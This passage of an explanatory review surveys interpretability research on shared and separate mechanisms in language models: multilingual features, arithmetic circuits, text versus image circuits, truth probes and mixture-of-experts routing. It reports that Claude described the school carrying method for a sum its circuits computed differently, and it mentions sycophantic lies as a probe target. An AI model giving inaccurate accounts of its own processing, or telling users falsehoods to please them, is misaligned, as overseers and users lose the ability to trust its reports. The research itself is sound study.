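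This does not mean that a shared middle depends on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another model on four languages without English. For each feature they calculated pₗ, the share of its activity that fell on language l, and the entropy

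H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ.

The entropy H is zero for a feature that responds to a single language and highest for one that responds to all languages equally. In every mixture, including the one without English, the average entropy rose in the middle layers and fell towards the final layers.

Grammar allows a finer test, because languages differ in the operations they require. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied verb endings in 29 languages and six models. They copied an attention head's output from a prompt with one subject, such as "he", into a prompt with another, such as "I", and measured how far the model's preference shifted to the matching verb form. Among languages that conjugate their verbs, the maps of important heads had an average correlation of 0.59. A broader measure also covered languages such as Swedish and Chinese, which don't mark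 the subject on the verb. On this measure, conjugating languages resembled one another much more than they resembled the non-marking languages. English came closer to the conjugating languages when the subject was "he", the only tested subject for which English verbs take an ending. The heads a model uses thus seem to depend more on the operation a text requires than on its language. The prompts were conjugation drills, though, and the heads may behave differently in ordinary sentences.

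### Code, sums and the semantic hub

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the same arrangement extends to other kinds of data. Early layers would convert text, code, images or sound into a common space, middle layers would compute in that space, and late layers would convert the result back. In the models studied, an English sentence and its Chinese translation had more similar vectors than mismatched sentences did, especially in the middle layers. The paper also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate vector to see which tokens it would favour. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word itself, from layer 17 of 32 until just before the end. After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured "and" over the item that came next. A model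 trained mainly on Chinese tended to favour Chinese in its middle layers even when the input was English.

The researchers also used English words to change how the models handled code and arithmetic. Adding the difference between "start" and "end" to the stream changed up to 67% of Python calls of the form range(end) into range(0, end). In sums such as "4=1+", adding a vector pointing from "three" towards "two" made the model write "2+1" instead of "3" in more than 90% of cases at the most effective strength. The researchers took the extra "+1" as a sign that the edit had affected the model's reasoning. However, once the model has written "2", that token is part of its input, so the model could work out the missing "+1" from the text alone.

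Models that share no weights can also develop similar representations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that models trained separately on different languages develop partly compatible representations, as measured by CKA. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding for name circuits in separately trained models. Learning from texts about the same world could make separate circuits within one network similar too. The semantic hub results are harder to explain this way, since the vectors were similar without any rotation to align them and edits made with English words affected how other kinds of input were processed.

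### Addition outside arithmetic

General infrastructure is also unlikely to explain the reuse of very specific features. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses, on one of several parallel pathways, a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in astronomical tables, a table of business costs and academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

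The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 raise the score of "9", but they also feed the multiplication that leads to 27. Features that respond to the type of expression favour the multiplication. It is hard to say how common such reuse is, because attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the examples they published were successful cases.

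### Model size and training

Larger models do not consistently reuse more of their components across tasks and languages. Features overlapped more between translations in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts. Harrasse and colleagues found no rise in sharing in the middle layers of a four-layer model, although its training text was also simpler. But Gidi and colleagues saw no consistent trend across models from about half a billion to nine billion parameters, and in the GPT-2 family the overlap between the names and colours tasks fell with size. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

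That comparison was preliminary and covered only heads that act directly on the output. Half of the XL model's top heads for names still performed the same kind of function for colours. A larger network has more heads that can perform a given function, so two tasks may use the same method but rely mainly on different heads. The tasks would then have similar but separate circuits, which a study that classified heads only by function would fail to distinguish.

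Longer training has a clearer effect. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found that, in the middle layers of BLOOM-560M, the neurons for a concept in different languages overlapped more as training went on. Gidi and colleagues saw a similar increase for verb agreement in a larger BLOOM model. Parallel text (the same content in two languages) seems to matter less. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that close to 60% of neurons in the layers with the most sharing were language-agnostic between Finnish and English, regardless of how much parallel text was in the training data.

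### Common tools and the choice between them

A network could reuse many components without having a central mechanism that decides which to use, just as two programs on one computer can call the same sorting routine without exchanging any data and without the routine influencing when they call it. In the colour task, the inhibition heads were active alongside the content gatherers, and apparently nothing had switched them off even though they did not help. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from another prompt, the model's preference for the right colour became 1 to 3% stronger.

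Function vectors are closer to a mechanism of choice, because they affect which operation the later layers carry out. Opiełka and colleagues tested them on prompts with three examples of opposites, then two of translation into French, and finally the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. Adding the function vector for opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. This could happen without any component that compares the two tasks. If later layers respond to both task vectors in the residual stream, and each vector adds to the scores of its own answers, the stronger one determines the output. A selective mechanism would also suppress the translation task's internal activity once the opposites task prevailed, but the change in output probabilities is consistent with either explanation.

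## Separate mechanisms for the same task or fact

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 helps the model work out the year of a journal volume as well as complete sums. The feature supplies only the last digit, and other mechanisms produce the rest of the answer. A network can therefore reuse its parts across many contexts and still have no single method for a task. It can also use different parts when the same question is presented in a different form, for example as a picture instead of a sentence. Dividing a task among several mechanisms and switching mechanisms between contexts can both look like fragmentation, but only the switching suggests that different contexts have separate representations.

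### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They tested whether the models use one procedure for every pair of numbers, like the subtraction taught in schools, or remember answers. They located the circuit for arithmetic by swapping the outputs of individual attention heads and MLP layers between calculations. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer, which a probe could not reliably recover before layer 16 of 32.

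About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Most of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one number, such as whether the first is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern on their list.

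Silencing every neuron of one type lowered accuracy on the calculations that fit that type's pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other calculations fell less. Silencing 25 neurons per layer, chosen to suit each calculation, brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero. At earlier stages of Pythia's training, the neurons that made up the final mechanism already accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristics contributed, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

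These ablations are good evidence that the neurons matter for the predicted calculations, but weaker evidence that the neurons are unrelated to one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), a study of three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, where position along the length corresponds to a number's size and position around the turns corresponds to its remainders. They proposed that the models add by rotation, as on a clock. Suppose a clock face has the ten digits spaced 36 degrees apart, starting with 0 at 0 degrees. Adding the angles of any two digits gives the angle of the last digit of their sum. For example, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and the digit at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit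 of 15.

Both studies included GPT-J, and their accounts of it may be compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark distinguish components that build the helix for the sum from those that turn it into an answer. A neuron of the second kind has to respond to some range or remainder of the sum, so a researcher who examined it alone would probably classify it as a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that the periodic features found in earlier work are only part of a more complex mechanism. They also note that their models process a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that processes one digit at a time might be more likely to learn the school method.

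The results provide less evidence about sharing between tasks. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations were unique to that operation, so more than half also served at least one other.

### One sum through two pathways

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, as did a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). At the equals sign, some features represent the rough size of the two numbers and others represent their last digits, and each group feeds a separate pathway.

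| Step | Approximate pathway | Last-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the numbers | near 36, near 60 | ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Lookup | something near 36 plus something near 60 | 6 + 9 |
| Property of the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The labels are rough, so the numbers in the first column don't sum exactly. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two properties together select 95. This method works whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true sum. It needs no separate step for carrying, because the approximate pathway works with entire numbers rather than separate digits. Ameisen and colleagues also found a pathway of intermediate precision, which narrows the range further.

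The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit pathway and left the approximate one mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, although the same pattern might predict 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6. These results therefore support the separation between the pathways better than they support the exact account of what happens when one fails.

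Some of this piecemeal structure follows from the architecture. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, say u(a) + v(b), before the nonlinear function is applied. It follows that

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is high, so at least one bracket on the right must also be high. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not make 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the network needs intermediate features for particular combinations. Even a network with a general method for addition would have parts that look like entries in a table.

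When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for the answer in this longer conversation did not match that description, because it contained the same input, lookup and sum features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the circuits that add arose from whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate. This split between explaining and adding is a clearer case of fragmentation than the two pathways, which work together on one answer. The circuits that explain the sum seem to have access to its result, but they either cannot access the intermediate steps or do not use them.

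### The same question about a text and a picture

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared how three models that accept both text and images process each. They wrote a text version and an image version of five tasks. In the counting task, the model sees either a list such as "car flower banana" or a picture of the same objects, then answers how many bananas there are. For each version, they found the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance, treating each attention head or neuron at each position as a separate component.

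The text and image circuits overlapped by only 18% on average. Corrected for chance, the overlap was close to zero where the models processed the list or picture and 38% at the final position, where they produced the answer. It was only 12% at the question, even though the wording was almost identical in both versions.

Different components may still do the same work, so the researchers built hybrid circuits. They replaced the text circuit's question-processing components with those from the image circuit and disabled everything outside this hybrid. Performance hardly changed. The answer-producing components were also interchangeable, and both exchanges worked in the other direction too. Exchanging the components that processed the list or picture reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components.

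Nikankin and colleagues interpret the interchangeable components as a form of redundancy, which seems right but weakens the case for separate circuits at those positions. If several sets of components can do the same job, a search may return different sets even when the model works in the same way. Li and Subramani's two methods found quite different circuits for a single task. The natural baseline for the 12% is therefore the overlap between two circuits for the same text task, found from different samples of prompts. There is stronger evidence that the models process the list and the picture differently, because exchanging the components that do this processing failed.

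The models were less accurate on images than on text, and the researchers suspected that the visual information reached a text-like format too late. The vectors for parts of an image became more similar to those for the corresponding words as they passed through the layers, but by then later positions had already received much of the information they use. The researchers therefore recorded the image vectors from a layer in the second half of the model, then ran the model again with those vectors inserted into a layer in the first half. This raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap with text. Doing the same with text usually helped less, so the extra processing alone does not explain the gain.

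The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on questions about people and landmarks to 17.8 for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene. The researchers chose the best pair of layers for each case and could not account for the remaining two-thirds of the gap. But the repair required no training, which suggests that the later circuits could already use the visual information if it arrived in time. On this evidence, the models have separate input stages that lead into a partly shared process, much as the semantic hub hypothesis proposes.

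### Yellow bananas and true statements

A model can use more than one mechanism for the same fact even when the input is always text. Will Douglas Heaven's article "The new biologists" (MIT Technology Review, *10 Breakthrough Technologies* issue, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared how Claude handles correct and incorrect claims about bananas. Claude agrees that a banana is yellow and denies that it is red. According to the article, one part of the model supplies the fact that bananas are yellow, and another supplies the judgement that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true, although one might expect Claude to check both claims against the same stored information.

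Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that calls pizza the best food on one page and pasta the best on another, where it would be a mistake to ask what the book really thinks. He says this matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. Predicting a model's behaviour in a new situation requires assumptions about its internal state, and these may fail if the model lacks the mental coherence that most people have.

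The article is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion because it describes a difference between internal paths but no intervention on them. Some difference is expected anyway, since processing that leads to "yes" must differ somewhere from processing that leads to "no", and judging a statement requires a comparison that recalling a colour does not. Both mechanisms could still start from the same representation of the banana's colour. Replacing "yellow" with "blue" in that representation would help test this. If the replacement changed the answer about the colour but not the judgement about the statement, the judgement would have some other source.

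### Directions for truth

Researchers have made more measurements for truth in general. They train a linear probe to separate true from false statements in one dataset and test it on another. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that the truth directions found this way transfer between datasets. Later results are mixed. They are usually reported as an AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means that the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones.

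*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for three datasets of general factual questions transferred to one another, while most pairs of tasks had what it calls near-orthogonal directions. But it counted any cosine below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, which means any angle of more than 60 degrees. Unrelated directions in a model's stream are much closer to perpendicular than that, so two directions with a cosine of 0.4 would still be considerably similar. In a starker example from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a dataset of hallucinated answers. A new probe trained on that dataset scored 0.99, and the cosine between the two directions had an absolute value of only 0.08.

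These failures can occur even if the model represents truth the same way in every domain, because a probe may learn a mixture of truth and another feature. Suppose the stream contains two numbers for a sentence such as "Paris is in France". The first is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is +1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it is not. In sentences without "not", the two numbers always agree, so a probe that adds the first number to twice the second makes no mistakes. The true sentence "Paris is not in Japan" has the values +1 and −1, so the probe gives it 1 − 2 = −1 and labels it false. The probe mislabels every negated sentence, even though the first number represents truth the same way in all sentences.

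A model can seem to have no common direction for truth when researchers test only an early layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. From layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on such statements, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUC was near zero on the negated versions. In the middle layers they generalised well. The choice of model may also matter, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that it affects generalisation more than the choice of probe does.

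Wording can also make the usual baseline of 50% accuracy misleading. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamined the results of Marks and Tegmark and trained a second classifier on only the words of each statement. When trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", this classifier got every answer wrong, presumably because the same number patterns now had the opposite meaning. The published probes had scored 7% with Llama 2 13B and 55% with Llama 2 70B. Although 55% is close to chance, its distance from the word classifier's 0% suggests that the larger model's activations contained information beyond wording that the probe could use on the new statements.

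Training a probe on several domains at once usually helps it transfer. In *The Confidence Manifold*, this improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models, by 42 percentage points in one case, though older GPT-2 models gained at most about five points. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B transferred to one another's types but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model says something false to please the user. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each.

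That success does not prove that the model uses a single representation either. If one direction carries truth in science questions, another carries it in conversations with a user, and each is inactive in the other setting, then the sum of the two will work in both. Training a probe without one domain and then testing it on that domain is more informative, and changing the model's judgements by intervening along the direction would be better still. A comparison with base models, which have had no training as assistants, also supports the sycophancy result. The probes transferred better to sycophantic lies in those models, and their directions were more similar. Post-training thus seems to have made the model's representations of the two kinds of truth less alike.

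*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists further reports of weak transfer and of probes that fail after a paraphrase or a typo. It also investigates whether confounding differences between the answers in a single training set cause these failures, in which case the problem would lie in the data rather than the model.

Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes uniformity among its requirements for a model to have beliefs, meaning that a technique for measuring beliefs must work across a wide range of domains. They saw weak evidence against a strong form of uniformity in the models of the time. Whether the requirement is met depends partly on the state of research, because beliefs about different subjects could sit in different layers and still meet it if researchers had a theory of where to look.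 Uniformity is therefore compatible with fragmentation, since such a theory could let researchers measure many separate copies. Another of their requirements, that the model use the representation when it produces text, is closer to what an intervention tests.

### Good predictions from disordered networks

The evidence so far concerns particular tasks, but Kumar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that training normally produces disordered representations. They call this the Fractured Entangled Representation hypothesis. A fractured network splits a single concept into disconnected and partly redundant pieces. If the network is also entangled, these pieces are mixed with pieces of other concepts, so behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

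Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Some evolved through an open-ended search, and the researchers trained others by the standard method to draw the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks had far more orderly internal representations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the two kinds of representation as equivalent in ordinary use but different under intervention, like the shared and copied toy models.

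The experiment shows that a network can produce good output without being well organised. It is uncertain how far this result applies to language models. A network that draws only one picture has little efficiency to gain from sharing mechanisms, but a language model could gain much more, because the same country or the same sum comes up in many of the texts it processes.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues studied a richer task. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems that obey Newton's law of gravity. To test whether the model had learned the law, they used an inductive bias probe. They repeatedly trained the model a little further on small artificial datasets consistent with the law, and examined how it generalised from each one to new cases. A model organised around Newtonian mechanics should generalise in ways that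 follow Newton's laws.

The model predicted orbits accurately but did not extend the new data in this way. After further training to output the force on a planet, it produced values that did not fit Newton's law, and the best-fitting formula differed between samples of solar systems. It behaved as if it had local rules but no shared law. The original task may not have required one, though, because a planet's path around a star is roughly an ellipse, and a model can extend an ellipse from earlier positions without representing mass or force. The test also measures what a model learns easily from new data, which is related to, but not the same as, how it made its original predictions.

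### Size and redundancy

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models will be better organised, a belief Kumar and colleagues call representational optimism. It was also mixed for shared components. The truth probes for Llama 2 improved greatly between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but this result compares only two models. Joint training helped newer models much more than GPT-2, but those models differ from GPT-2 in much besides size. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found a similar pattern of successes and failures in an eight-billion-parameter Llama, and Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found heuristics at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

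Another reply is that several mechanisms for one answer may make a network more reliable. In the case of subtraction, silencing all the heuristics of one type left most of the accuracy intact. Many small contributions can also average out the interference that superposition causes. If n mechanisms have independent errors of the same size, averaging them divides the error by √n, so 25 mechanisms would reduce it to a fifth. The reliability argument does not apply to the two pathways for 36 + 59, since the answer requires both the estimate of 92 and the final digit 5.

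Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a simpler kind of redundancy when it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. Normally the two support each other. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step route outweighed the shortcut. If the shortcut had been stronger, the model would still have answered "Austin" even though its representation of the state had changed. This redundancy makes an answer more robust while the facts stay the same, but it can produce contradictions when new information reaches only one of the mechanisms.

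## Mixture-of-experts models, where contexts use different parameters by design

In a dense transformer, every token passes through every neuron of every MLP, so if two contexts rely on separate mechanisms there, training has created that separation within shared weights. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has some separation built in. In most or all of its layers, a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the MLP, and only a few of them run on each token. This lets the model store more without more computation per token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the ten top-ranked models with published designs were all MoE models. A chemistry question and a love story can run through partly different weights in an MoE model, so these models seem a likely place to find fragmentation.

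### How the router chooses

At each MoE layer, a matrix called the router multiplies the token's stream vector h and produces a score for every expert. The k experts with the highest scores run. Each of them computes an output from the same h, as an ordinary MLP would, and the layer adds a weighted sum of the outputs to the stream. If T is the set of chosen experts, rᵢ the score of expert i and Eᵢ(h) its output, the layer adds

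y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(h), with gᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ),

where both sums run over the experts in T.

Suppose a layer has eight experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 0.2, 1.9, −0.5, 0.7, 1.1, −1.2, 0.0 and 0.4. Experts 2 and 5 have the highest scores. Since exp(1.9) is about 6.69 and exp(1.1) about 3.00, their weights are 6.69/9.69 = 0.69 and 0.31, and the layer adds 0.69E₂(h) + 0.31E₅(h). The layer doesn't run the other six experts for this token. The next layer has its own experts and its own router, which selects among them separately. With eight experts there are only 28 possible pairs per layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with 128 experts per layer and k = 8, has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations in each layer.

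Some designs also include shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) used them and also divided the layer into many smaller experts. Shared experts are meant to learn what every context needs, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn it. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, has two shared experts and 64 routed ones, six of which run on each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared experts, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

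### How load balancing spreads a topic across experts

Left alone, training tends to settle on a few experts, because the ones that run most also learn most. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version,

L = ‖p̄ − u‖²,

where p̄ lists the average probability that the router gives each expert over a batch of tokens, and every entry of u is 1 divided by the number of experts. If the router divides a batch equally between two of eight experts, L = 2(0.5 − 0.125)² + 6(0.125)² = 0.375. If it uses all eight equally, L is zero.

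If a batch contains only legal text, the penalty is lowest when that text uses every expert equally, which discourages a legal expert from forming. In a batch with equal amounts of eight topics, one expert per topic would be perfectly balanced. The size of the sample over which developers measure balance therefore matters. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found more concentrated routing when the penalty covered the whole training batch instead of small pieces of it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found that balancing experts without this penalty, by adjusting a bias on each expert's score, produced more specialisation by domain than penalising imbalance within each sequence. Weak specialisation may therefore reflect how developers trained a model more than how much its contexts have in common.

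Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also prove, for their simplified case, that the penalty trains the router to ignore any direction that all tokens share, which would otherwise push every token towards the same experts. They saw this effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b but not in Trinity-Mini, which has no balancing penalty. The two models also differ in their training algorithms, so the penalty may not fully explain the difference.

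### Specialists, generalists and mixtures

Early reports differed on whether experts specialise by topic. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes a model with eight experts per layer and k = 2, whose router distributed tokens from scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles in nearly the same way. *OpenMoE* (2024) also found little specialisation by topic, and found that routing depended strongly on the token's identity. *OLMoE* (2024), whose open model has 64 experts per layer and k = 8, reported more specialisation by topic. One expert in its seventh layer specialised in geographical terms. Another specialised in family words and was among the three most active experts on books, where such words are common.

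Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small "standing committee" of experts does much of the processing in every domain. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. They averaged the routing weight each expert received in each domain, then compared the top k experts across domains. The Jaccard overlap between domains averaged 0.87 in all three models, although it fell as low as 0.53 in Qwen3. The committee in each layer consisted of the experts that were in the top k for more than 80% of domains and best combined high rank with stable rank. It had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of the layer's routing weight.

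The researchers read the routing at the last token of each question, where the model has to choose an answer whatever the subject. Experts might specialise by topic while the model reads the question and still overlap heavily at that point. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but their members were often different. In six of the 14 layers they reported, the web-text and MMLU committees had no experts in common. These results show concentrated routing on both kinds of text, but they only weakly support the idea that a single committee serves every context.

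*PreMoE* (2025) found almost the opposite pattern in the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer. It ranked the experts for each domain and measured how many the domains shared at different cut-offs. The last column gives the overlap between two random sets of the same size.

| Experts compared per domain | Shared between domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 128 | 80–86% | 50% |
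| Top 16 | 28–42% | 6% |
| Top 2 | 4–16% | 1% |

The experts that matter most to a domain are mostly specific to that domain here, though the overlap between domains is well above chance at every cut-off. The two studies used different models and ranked experts differently, so it is hard to tell which difference explains their disagreement.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the stream, including the router's weight, and selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples shared 58–74% of these neurons if they came from the same domain and 15–24% if they came from different domains. Many of a domain's neurons were in experts that also served other domains, which helps to explain why counting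 experts can make specialisation look weak. Even within a subject area, the neurons selected for multiple-choice questions and for generated text overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. Studying only multiple-choice questions could therefore make different domains look more alike than they are.

An expert can also have several unrelated specialities. In *RouterInterp* (2026), Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects a given expert. They then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average. A single speciality would give one group, and random assignment would give about 16.6. Some experts responded to unrelated topics, such as C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. Topics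 like these rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without much interference, much as features in superposition share dimensions.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, instead describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Their short descriptions predicted most experts' activity well, scoring above 0.8 out of 1, but they tested each description on passages where the expert had its largest effect. When Lasy and colleagues tested the same method on a wider range of passages with stricter scoring, it averaged 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. An expert may well have one narrow task that accounts for most of its strongest activity, along with many other tasks.

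*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that routing depends on the language in early and late layers but is much more similar across languages in the middle. Dense models show a similar pattern. Pushing other languages towards middle-layer experts that are often active in English improved performance. Ye and colleagues tracked the sequence of top experts that each token passes through, and found that tokens with the same sequence in the middle layers often had related meanings. For example, "overseas" had the same sequence as two Chinese equivalents, while the colon had different sequences in clock times and in Python code.

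### Removing experts

Ablation is a better guide to what the experts contribute. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) ranked DeepSeek-R1's experts separately for mathematics, science and programming. They removed the experts that ranked in the top 128 for only one domain and tested the model on all three.

| Experts removed | Mathematics score | Science score | Programming score |
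|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Programming only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Removing each domain's experts lowered scores by 8 to 12 points in that domain and by at most about two points in others. This is good evidence that some parameters matter much more to one domain than to others. Yet the model kept more than 80% of its original score in the affected domain, so most of its ability there did not depend on those experts.

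Dong and colleagues also kept only half of the experts, using 25 examples from the target domain to choose them. The model then averaged 66.6 over eight benchmarks, compared with 67.2 for the full model and 17.4 with a random half. When they chose a single half for all the domains together, the average was still 61.5. So the model can do without half of its experts in a single domain, but much the same half can serve many domains.

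Suppressing the standing committee also hurts performance. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, MMLU accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model often gave no answer. They did not compare this with suppressing other heavily used experts, so the drop may come from removing so much of the layer's output.

Smaller removals can have little effect. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that removing seven of OLMoE's eight active experts in one early or middle layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, equivalent to a fall of less than about 8% in the probability of the correct token. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, a fall of about 35%. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) reports no reliable selective damage after removing one expert linked to religion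 from one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, perhaps because the stream keeps what earlier layers added.

For some facts, a model depends on the same experts in different languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) identified experts linked to each answer by using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. Disabling these experts left GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. Disabling experts linked to a different question did only slightly more damage than disabling random ones. The remaining 312 questions are harder to interpret because the search may have missed some of the experts.

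### Different experts, one stream

Contexts that use different experts can still share representations. All the experts in a layer read the same stream and add to it, and the attention heads normally have the same weights in every context. Suppose an attention head writes "Peru" into the stream during a quiz and also during a novel. The router may send the quiz token to experts 2 and 5 and the novel's token to experts 1 and 7. Each expert has its own weights for reading "Peru", but all four can read the same direction. However, expert 2 might write Peru's language along one direction and expert 7 along another, in which case later components would have to read both.

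Routing statistics also leave out much of what the stream contains. Ye and colleagues point out that a router can respond to at most one direction per expert. If a layer has 32 experts and the stream has thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the stream has no effect on which experts run in that layer, although the chosen experts still process it. In all six models they studied, information about language, token identity and position was mostly in the part that doesn't affect routing. Two contexts could therefore have much in common but use different experts, or differ in language but use the same ones.

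Athmaram and colleagues provide some evidence that experts chosen in different contexts write in a common format. They identified the middle-layer experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses most often for Chinese words about religion, then raised those experts' scores while the model continued neutral English prompts such as "Let me tell you about". The probability of English religious words rose to 0.83%, about seven times its level when they raised the scores of random experts. The rest of the network could evidently turn what these experts wrote into English.

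The intervention gave each promoted expert a weight of about 0.96, more than twice what a top expert normally receives. In a test with a weight closer to normal, the probability was still about 3.5 times its level without the intervention. But concept steering hardly changed the generated text, and only two of the nine concepts, religion and money, showed strong effects. The experiment also promoted whole experts, which contain many features, so it does not identify which representation produced the effect.

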